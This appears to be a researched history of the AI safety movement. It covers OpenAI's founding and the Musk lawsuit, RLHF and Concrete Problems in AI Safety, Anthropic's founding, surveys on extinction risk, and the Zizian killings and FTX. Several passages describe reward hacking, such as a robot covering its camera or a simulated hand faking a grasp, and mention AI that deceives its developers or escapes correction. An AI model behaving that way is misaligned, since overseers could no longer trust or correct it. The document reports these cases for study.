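By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed far more computing power. Sutskever explained in June that researchers could now run a single experiment on hundreds of processors, so a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. In July he asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI groups, had about 100,000. He also predicted that within three years AI would completely solve robotics and prove a long-standing open theorem, neither of which happened by 2020.

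Donations seemed unlikely to pay for this, so the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted to appoint four board members at first, with three seats for the other founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. Brockman understood that Musk also wanted 50% to 60% of the shares.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been wrong to go along with this. They had founded OpenAI partly because they feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and the proposed structure would let Musk create one. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive. They admitted that hopes of financial gain had influenced their own decisions. Musk replied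 within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the non-profit.

OpenAI stayed a non-profit for the time being. According to notes by Shivon Zilis, an adviser in touch with both sides, Altman said that Holden Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a company and had perhaps offered more money if OpenAI dropped it. Open Philanthropy had promised its $30 million only six months earlier. The evidence is third-hand, but it is a rare sign of a safety donor trying to influence a company's structure. OpenAI's safety staff also had some influence. In January 2018 they raised concerns about a plan to sell a new cryptocurrency, which OpenAI soon abandoned.

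Musk then said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" compared with Google. He favoured attaching it to his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that limited investors' returns and was controlled by the non-profit, and Microsoft invested in it. The non-profit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, which it used to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

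### The lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024. When the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, he was seeking more than $130 billion and accusing Altman and Brockman of swindling him and betraying OpenAI's founding purpose (Eva Roytburg, *Musk vs. Altman*, 2026). Fortune (2026) later gave the sum as $150 billion, which Musk wanted OpenAI to pay to a charitable trust. He also asked the court to undo the company's for-profit structure and accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break its obligations as a charity.

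On 18 May, after three weeks of trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. Because the jury decided the case on a filing deadline, the verdict does not show whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to Musk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the trial exposed the flaws and outsize ambitions of the few billionaires who steer AI.

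The exhibits also include evidence of Musk's motives. On 26 December 2018, ten months after he left the board, he wrote that the probability of OpenAI being relevant was 0% and that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. So he was still worried about DeepMind when he no longer had a role at OpenAI to defend. Years later, when investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he called it "a bait and switch".

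OpenAI and Musk each chose which emails to publish. OpenAI put some on its blog in 2024 to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company, and Musk's lawyers used others to show that the founders had promised him a charity. Many messages also refer to phone calls that left no record. The emails are therefore more reliable evidence of what the founders feared and wanted at the time than of what they agreed to. The messages each side released are consistent about the fear of Google and DeepMind.

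### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The old worries reached machine-learning specialists through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published in June 2016. The six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a designer did not intend, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways it could happen:

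1. Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. Reward hacking: designers reward the robot when it sees no mess, so it covers its camera.
3. Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owner has no time to check every item.
4. Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
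5. Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

In the first two cases the designer has specified the wrong goal, as Wiener had feared. In the third the designer knows the right goal, but checking whether the system has met it is too expensive. In the last two the system makes mistakes while learning or in unfamiliar conditions.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out superintelligence, which gave researchers who disliked Bostrom's arguments something they could measure. But its list of five problems did not include an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, or one that becomes too powerful for anyone to correct. Researchers could make progress on all five problems without reducing either danger.

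### Learning from human preferences

Christiano's best-known contribution addressed the third problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), he, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Legg and Amodei trained programs without writing down a goal for them. OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the work, although OpenAI's founders had started their company to compete with DeepMind. The method has three steps, which developers repeat:

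1. The program acts, and the system records short video clips of what it does.
2. A person watches two clips at a time and picks the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the first program trains to earn a high score from it.

The reward model gives each clip a total score *R*, and turns two scores into a prediction of which clip the person will prefer:

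P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73%. If people keep choosing B in such cases, training raises B's score relative to A's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so people never have to rate a clip on a scale.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. The method also worked for several Atari games, though not equally well. In the driving game Enduro, it produced better play than training on the real score, because people rewarded the program for approaching other cars before it had managed to overtake any.

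Christiano, the lead author, had argued for some years that an AI should learn what people would approve of. He saw this method as a first step towards supervising systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge unaided. The experiments also showed that the method can fail when people are easily fooled, because it rewards what looks good to the person watching. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

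OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its researchers, again including Christiano and Leike, reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although the new model had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The method was designed to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made AI much more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

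### OpenAI's charter

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to declare that it would not risk destroying the world in a race. OpenAI's charter, published on 9 April 2018, similarly promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

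The clause addresses a real danger, since two nearly level laboratories have a strong reason to skip safety tests. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, and its founders started it because they did not trust the leading laboratory. The charter sets no penalty for breaking the promise, and it is unclear which rival OpenAI should help if several are close to AGI at once. The charter is firmer about secrecy, stating that OpenAI expects to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons, much as Sutskever had suggested privately two years earlier.

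### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei had led much of OpenAI's research, including the work on GPT-3. He left in December 2020, and several colleagues left with him or soon afterwards. In 2021 he and his sister Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million.

OpenAI's announcement of the departure was friendly. It said the group planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and Altman wished them well. The journalist Karen Hao gives a harsher account in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book about OpenAI. She writes that Anthropic's founders took the danger that AI could devastate civilization more seriously than Altman did. They thought he had not been open about the Microsoft deal and told people what they wanted to hear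 to win their agreement. They came to see this behavior as immoral in someone with so much responsibility for humanity's future.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied leaving because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling AI, and pointed out that he had been involved in commercializing GPT-3. He said that his group had wanted to scale up models with more concern for safety, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. This is compatible with Hao's account, because he could have accepted the deal and still objected to how a colleague handled it. OpenAI's version is the least informative, since companies rarely explain quarrels in announcements. It was also a poor forecast, because Anthropic went on to sell AI products too.

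Anthropic justified building powerful models by arguing that safety researchers need to study them. That argument was more plausible in 2021 than it would have been in 2010, because universities could not afford the largest models and alignment researchers had already been moving to companies that could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure there, but he doubted this would still be true. According to Transformer, companies including OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their researchers could publish from about 2022. One former OpenAI employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

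### Did people who feared AI start the race to build it?

Critics of the safety community, and some of its members, say that it helped to create the danger it warned about. The charge depends on a chain of five steps:

1. The community's meetings and friendships helped people who wanted to build AGI to find money.
2. Fear of DeepMind and Google led Musk and Altman to start a competitor.
3. People who joined OpenAI because of safety made its models more capable.
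4. A quarrel that was partly about safety produced Anthropic, another competitor.
5. Competition made all of them move faster.

The evidence is strongest for the second step, because Altman and Musk stated their reasons in private emails before a lawsuit gave either of them a reason to slant his account. Both were ambitious as well as concerned about safety, and Musk disliked the idea of anyone else being in control. But without their concern about safety, it is hard to explain why they chose a non-profit or why Musk was so anxious about DeepMind.

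The first step is weaker. Yudkowsky made an introduction, and Thiel provided 70% of DeepMind's first funding when few investors took AGI seriously. But Thiel wanted AGI sooner. The summit attracted both enthusiasts and people worried about AI, and DeepMind benefited mainly from the enthusiasts.

On the third step, Hao writes that code generation, learning from human feedback and the study of scaling laws all began at OpenAI as safety projects. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) is a good example, since four of its ten authors went on to found Anthropic. It found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, *C*:

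error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the error by about 11%, if the developers also choose the right model size and have enough data. Safety researchers can use such a formula to anticipate stronger models, and executives can use it to justify spending ten times as much. GPT-3 followed four months later.

The fourth step is right about Anthropic's founding, but the company did not add much to the pressure at first. By its own account, it had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic had held back out of caution, but one company's restraint achieves little if a rival does not do the same.

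As for the fifth step, competition raised salaries from OpenAI's first day, and the founders used Google's lead to argue for more computers. After ChatGPT appeared, Google hurried to release its own chatbot. It is much harder to measure how many months or years this competition saved.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of the community reply that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would have produced such companies anyway. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. It ran on two graphics processors made for video games. Google and Facebook were soon hiring the field's leading researchers, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's laboratory, thought fears of extinction were absurd. Google researchers invented the transformer,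 the design behind today's language models, in 2017. That year a group at the Chinese company Baidu, which had no safety project in mind, also reported that errors fall predictably as models and data grow.

OpenAI's own emails support this reply. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that the simplest early ideas about neural networks had been right and had only lacked modern hardware. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that AI's core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s and that computing power might be sufficient for AGI. Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference that year, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Both men had an interest in making their claims, since Sutskever was asking for processors and Karpathy was recommending a merger with Tesla. But Google clearly had far more people, papers and computers than OpenAI.

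This makes it very unlikely that advanced AI depended on anyone's fear of it, but the reply is less convincing about timing. If the price of computing halves every two years, a laboratory willing to spend eight times as much on a single model as the others can train in 2020 a model that they could afford only in 2026. Google had the money to do this before OpenAI did, but chose to spread its computers over many projects. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano conceded that his work on human feedback had probably sped up progress, but he thought the effect was small because others would soon have found ways to make language models useful.

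It seems reasonable to conclude that people who feared AI joined the race early but did not cause it, and probably brought some of its results forward by a few years at most. They had more influence over who took part. Without them, Google might have led for longer, with less pressure to release its models quickly, and might have employed fewer people who thought the models could be dangerous. Hao reports that online forums for effective altruism and AI safety encouraged members to take jobs at the leading companies to influence them, and that new recruits replaced many of the safety staff OpenAI had lost to Anthropic.

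## Surveys and counts: who belongs and what they believe

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on AI safety. Estimates of how many there are, who they are and what they believe come from headcounts, questionnaires and analyses of publications, and many of the results depend on who was counted and how the questions were worded.

### How many people work on AI safety

In the most detailed headcount, from September 2025, a researcher estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same researcher had counted 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. The researcher looked for organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, checked their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then guessed how many people at each worked on safety.

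Readers who knew the organisations soon found both undercounts and overcounts. The list showed 10 technical workers at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, but a member of the centre counted about 18. It showed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but an employee thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on AI safety. One organisation appeared twice. The list also omitted many Chinese groups and university researchers who do not call their work AI safety, so the true total is probably higher.

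The count is less useful for measuring growth. To estimate earlier years, the researcher gave each organisation its 2025 staff in every year since its founding, so the estimate for 2010 includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind, which had barely begun. This makes the early field look too large, so the growth figure of 21% a year for technical staff is probably too low. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals makes growth look too fast, because the 2025 list included organisations that had been left out of the 2022 list.

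Many more people are trying to enter the field. AI safety fellowship programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of full-time workers in the 2025 count.

### Who answers the communities' own surveys

LessWrong's 2013 survey drew 1,636 responses, mostly from people who saw a post about it on the site. Nearly nine in ten were men, and about a quarter had come to LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The survey also asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100. Even on Yudkowsky's own forum, more people chose an engineered pandemic than AI.

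Scott Alexander recruits for his surveys through his popular blog. They are much larger, with about 8,000 responses in 2020 and 6,000 in 2024, but they describe the blog's readers, many of whom have never considered themselves rationalists.

The latest large survey of effective altruists, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than in 2022. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, repeats its main findings that 68.8% of respondents were male, 75% were white, and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32.4. Only 4.5% leaned right. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, at least half of respondents thought each listed cause deserved significant resources, including mental health, which received the fewest high ratings.

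All of these people chose to answer, and that alone can change the results considerably. Suppose that 60% of effective altruists are men, and that 30% of the men but only 20% of the women fill in the survey. The share of men among the respondents is then

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 69%,

which is what the survey found. There is no evidence that men are in fact keener to answer, but nobody can rule it out, because nobody has a list of all effective altruists to compare with the sample.

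When the share of respondents on the left fell between 2022 and 2024, one reader guessed that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. The organisers were able to check this by matching some people's answers across the two surveys. Of the 228 matched respondents who had placed themselves on the left in 2022, 154 still did in 2024 and 61 had moved to the centre left. People on the left were only slightly more likely than people in the centre to have no match (77% against 74%). At least some of the decline therefore came from people changing their views or how they labelled them.

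Alexander argued in 2022 that self-selection makes a survey useless as a census but does much less harm to findings about how two traits are related. This is often true, but not when both traits affect who answers. If people mostly take a survey because they are either very worried about AI or very sociable, the worried respondents will seem less sociable than the others even if the two traits are unrelated in the community as a whole.

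### What AI researchers think about extinction

Surveys of AI researchers began long before there was an AI safety community. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to his summary, quoted in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), about half of those who answered thought the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" was negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

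In a questionnaire sent out in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to the worst option, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Average for the worst option |
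|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The people who went to conferences about general AI were the most worried and also the most likely to reply. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the average from 18% to about 12%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups came, so those people knew who was asking. The 8% from the most cited authors is a better guide to mainstream opinion at the time, though it is based on 29 people.

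The research group AI Impacts, which started at MIRI, has since run three much larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The question about the long-run effect of human-level AI went to respondents generally, while the questions about AI advances and about control each went to only a random subset.

| Year | Replies | Response rate | What respondents put a probability on | Median |
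|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | The long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same | 5% |
| 2022 | | | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2022 | | | People's inability to control AI causes it | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad | 5% |
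| 2023 | | | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | | | People's inability to control AI causes it | 10% |

The median answer to the standard question was 5%, so half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Many people who had nothing to do with AI safety evidently thought extinction was possible. But answers varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to the 2023 question about AI advances. This is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

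The wording made a large difference. In both years, the median was twice as high for the question about control, even though an extinction that happens because people cannot control AI is also an extinction caused by AI advances, and so cannot be more probable. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the disaster easier to imagine, and so seem more likely. Rationalists have warned each other about this bias since the Sequences.

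Answers about dates were even more sensitive to wording. In 2023, respondents on the whole gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart. The researchers therefore had no settled forecast for a survey to uncover, and their 5% is best read as "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it".

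About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part. They may have been less interested in the future of AI than those who did, or busier. An event at Harvard shows how much an audience's interests can affect the answer. Its organisers put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to people who had come to hear about existential risk from AI. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer before anyone spoke was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the researchers' figure. The surveys were more than two years apart, and progress in AI during that time may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably reflects who attended.

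### Other ways of asking researchers

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and found that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not their main worry about AI.

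These results are compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction. Someone who gives that estimate may still expect AI to do more good than harm, and may worry most about disinformation because it is already happening. The UCL figures are good evidence that most AI researchers were not preoccupied with extinction in 2024, but they can't show that they thought the risk was negligible.

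In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, those least worried about AI risk were also the least familiar with safety concepts such as instrumental convergence. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Explaining these ideas more widely may increase concern, but the lack of concern could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people rarely read about dangers they find implausible.

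Newer evidence suggests more alarm, though from different groups of people. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers chose specialists, who worked at leading AI companies or had published on self-improving AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A survey in 2016 would probably not have found such a majority, but its members may agree on very little, because "slowing or stopping" covers both a few extra months of testing and a permanent ban.

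### Disagreement among safety researchers

People who work on AI safety disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. One was mainly concerned about people misusing models that anyone can download.

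They also differed on the technology. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with improvements, while four expected something quite different. Four thought AI would probably improve very suddenly once it could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Asked about the community's mistakes, some named its support for leading AI companies, which had encouraged a race, and others named its campaign for a pause. Several thought it had relied too much on theory or been too insular.

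The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so seven people supporting the takeover story does not mean the other ten opposed it. The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions, which would exaggerate disagreement. But nobody from MIRI was available, which would hide some disagreement, because MIRI's staff would have defended the takeover story more firmly than almost anyone. Several respondents criticised them in their absence. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, but they disagreed about how it might arise and what to do about it.

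### Who writes about what, and with whom

Publications show what people work on, whether or not they answer surveys. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment papers and posts from LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, and used a computer to group the texts by similarity. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel, including governance and the theoretical foundations of alignment. Including forum posts was sensible because much safety research appears only online. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites Kirchner and colleagues in explaining why it also looks beyond peer-reviewed papers.

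In a December 2025 study of conference papers, Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could explain the division they had found between the safety and ethics camps. They kept the co-author network fixed and repeatedly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among its members. The shuffled networks almost never divided as sharply as the real one. The links between the camps depend on few people. About 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of co-author links within a single camp from 83% to 91%.

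This is strong evidence of separation but weak evidence of hostility. Scientists mostly coauthor papers with people in their own laboratory who know the same methods, so two friendly fields, such as computer vision and speech recognition, might look just as separate.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to measuring hostility. They gathered 3,555 papers, half from the two main conferences on AI ethics and half from AI safety, including preprints by 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored how far each paper dealt with the other field's arguments and combined the concerns of both. It placed 95.4% of the papers in the study's "disengagement" category. Only 32 papers (0.9%) tried to discredit the other side, and these came disproportionately from ethics. Another 59 seriously tried to connect the two fields.

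Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, which makes it a loaded word for most of that 95%. A paper on measuring bias in loan decisions, for example, has no particular reason to mention superintelligence. Most authors in both fields ignore each other in the research literature, and the bitter exchanges that followed the public letters of 2023 took place mainly elsewhere.

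### What the public thinks

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News on how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

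A September 2026 poll for Politico found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, Forlini reports. The poll sampled 2,064 adults, according to Express News' Urdu report *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026). It followed warnings from figures in the industry, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days before the poll.

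The figures of 53% and 63%, a year apart, do not show that fear of extinction rose, because the two polls asked different questions. Chance probably does not explain the gap, since with samples of this size it moves each figure by only two or three percentage points either way. But someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% can reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely. That person would count as worried in Politico's poll and unworried in YouGov's. For the same reason, the polls cannot show whether the public is more frightened than AI researchers, whose median answer was also 5%.

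Fear of AI also does not necessarily mean support for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about what AI could do for science and concerned that it might take people's jobs.

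## Court records and personal accounts of harm

Criminal and bankruptcy court records, and the accounts former members have written or given to journalists, are better evidence of harm in these communities than surveys. Surveys are a poor guide to how often members were harmed, because people who are badly hurt tend to leave and stop answering. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, who had given millions to AI safety, of fraud. Prosecutors have charged five people from a small group known as the Zizians with murder, but none of those cases is known to have reached a verdict. Most accounts of psychological and sexual abuse never came before a court.

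### The Zizians' break with the community

Ziz LaSota came to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI. Courthouse News reports that she gained a following for her radical ideas about AI, veganism and gender, and that the group has roughly ten known members. Outsiders invented the name "Zizians". The people it refers to don't use it or accept that they have a leader.

LaSota believed that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting values. Her circle considered eating meat a grave wrong and complained that AI safety organisations ignored animals. Anna Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship at the Center for Applied Rationality, but a committee overruled her. After more staff raised concerns, the Center stopped inviting LaSota to its events. LaSota and her friends accused the Center and MIRI of misusing donations and discriminating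 against trans women.

In 2019 LaSota and three others, some of them in robes and masks, protested at a retreat in Occidental, California, where the Center was holding an event. A group of children was also on the site. After an emergency call, police wrongly believed the protesters had guns, came in force and arrested all four. The protesters accused the Center's staff of making a false report and sued the county for wrongful arrest and excessive force, but the court dismissed the lawsuit. In 2026 one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges. That person says they cut contact with the others in 2022, before any of the killings.

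The Zizians also drew on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how to choose when others can predict the choice. It recommends refusing to give in to blackmail, as in the case of Roko's basilisk. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and will otherwise do $1,000 of damage. He makes the threat only if he predicts that the victim will pay, and his predictions are right with probability *q*. A victim who always pays loses $100 × *q* on average, and one who always refuses loses $1,000 × (1 − *q*). Refusing loses less only if *q* is above about 91%. The group reportedly took the theory to mean that they must never yield to anything they saw as a serious wrong. But landlords and police officers rarely predict a stranger's principles that well, so in ordinary conflicts this policy mostly leads to more fights.

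Prosecutors have not relied on this theory to explain the killings. In one case they allege that the killer wanted to silence a witness, and in another they admit they do not know the motive.

### Six deaths

News reports variously mention six deaths, six homicides and four murders, all referring to the same events. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes these events state by state. Two of the six dead belonged to the group, and neither was killed by another member. The figure of four counts only the people outside the group. The murder charges cover five deaths because California prosecutors hold two members responsible for the death of a third.

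| Date and place | Who died | How | Who faces a murder charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, a member | Curtis Lind, the group's landlord, shot her during an attack on him | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Gunshots, at home | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko |
| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Stabbing | Maximilian Snyder |
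| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent | Gunshots, at a traffic stop | Teresa Youngblut |
| The same traffic stop | Ophelia Bauckholt, Youngblut's companion | Another agent shot her | Nobody |

The count does not include an associate who died by suicide in 2018. An anonymous rationalist blamed the death on a form of sleep deprivation that the group practised, and LaSota answered that the associate had not done it correctly.

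### The prosecutions in late 2026

Lind said he had gone to look at a water leak when someone hit him on the head. He woke with a sword through his torso and three of his renters standing over him with knives, then drew a gun and fired, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with attempted murder and with Borhanian's murder, on the theory that the attack caused her death. Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. In December 2025 a judge halted the case over doubts about Dao's mental competence. The trial is now due to start in January 2027.

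Lind would have been an important witness. According to Open Vallejo (2025), prosecutors allege that Snyder, then 22, lay in wait for Lind and stabbed him to stop him from testifying, and said that Snyder could face the death penalty. Snyder pleaded not guilty that March, according to Hopkins, and was still awaiting trial in February 2026. From jail, he dictated a long letter to Yudkowsky, describing himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it and said, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

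Michelle Zajko wrote in 2025 that she had not killed her parents and that her friends "aren't a murder cult", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Pennsylvania prosecutors charged her in June 2026 with two counts of first-degree murder and with conspiracy. The county's chief prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, told reporters he was certain she was in the house and had arranged the killings, but he did not know who had helped her or who had fired. "We don't have a smoking gun," he added, according to VTDigger (2026). Law & Crime reports that prosecutors also allege she drafted a list of mistakes made during the killings.

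In an earlier court filing, Zajko had suggested that her father might have shot her mother and then himself. Police found two shell casings near the bodies but no gun, so if she is right, someone must have removed the gun. The missing gun makes her suggestion less likely but doesn't show who fired the shots.

In Vermont, federal prosecutors allege that Youngblut opened fire on Maland, and they have said they will seek the death penalty. She pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers question whether the officers' accounts of the shooting are accurate (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). They also say that the government has given them little of its evidence in 18 months, and that recordings on officers' personal phones could disappear (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*). On 28 September, at the first hearing in more than a year, the judge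 said she would begin supervising the exchange of evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Zajko faces a separate federal charge of lying to a Vermont gun dealer, and prosecutors say that one of the guns she bought killed Maland.

No prosecutor is known to have charged LaSota with any of the killings. Maryland police arrested her in February 2025 with Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, after a landowner found them living in trucks. All three face state charges over guns, LSD and trespassing. Blank left jail a year after the arrest on $15,000 bail, on condition that he live alone and wear a tracker, according to *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026). Federal prosecutors have also charged LaSota with possessing guns as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She pleaded not guilty.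 Her lawyer doubted that she was competent to stand trial, and a judge ordered an evaluation. In November 2026 she was preparing to represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

Rationalists often point out that their organisations had expelled LaSota years before anyone died. This is a good defence of the organisations but a weaker one of rationalist ideas, because people can reject a community and still act on what they learned there.

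### FTX and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried had much closer ties to the leaders of effective altruism. In 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, encouraged him to take a well-paid job and give the money away. Bankman-Fried became a trader, founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and started the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019.

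In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, with AI among its main subjects. MacAskill advised it. By the end of June the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. FTX gave about $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and $1.25 million to Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Bankman-Fried's companies also invested $500 million in Anthropic. For a few months, researchers who had relied on Open Philanthropy had a second very large donor.

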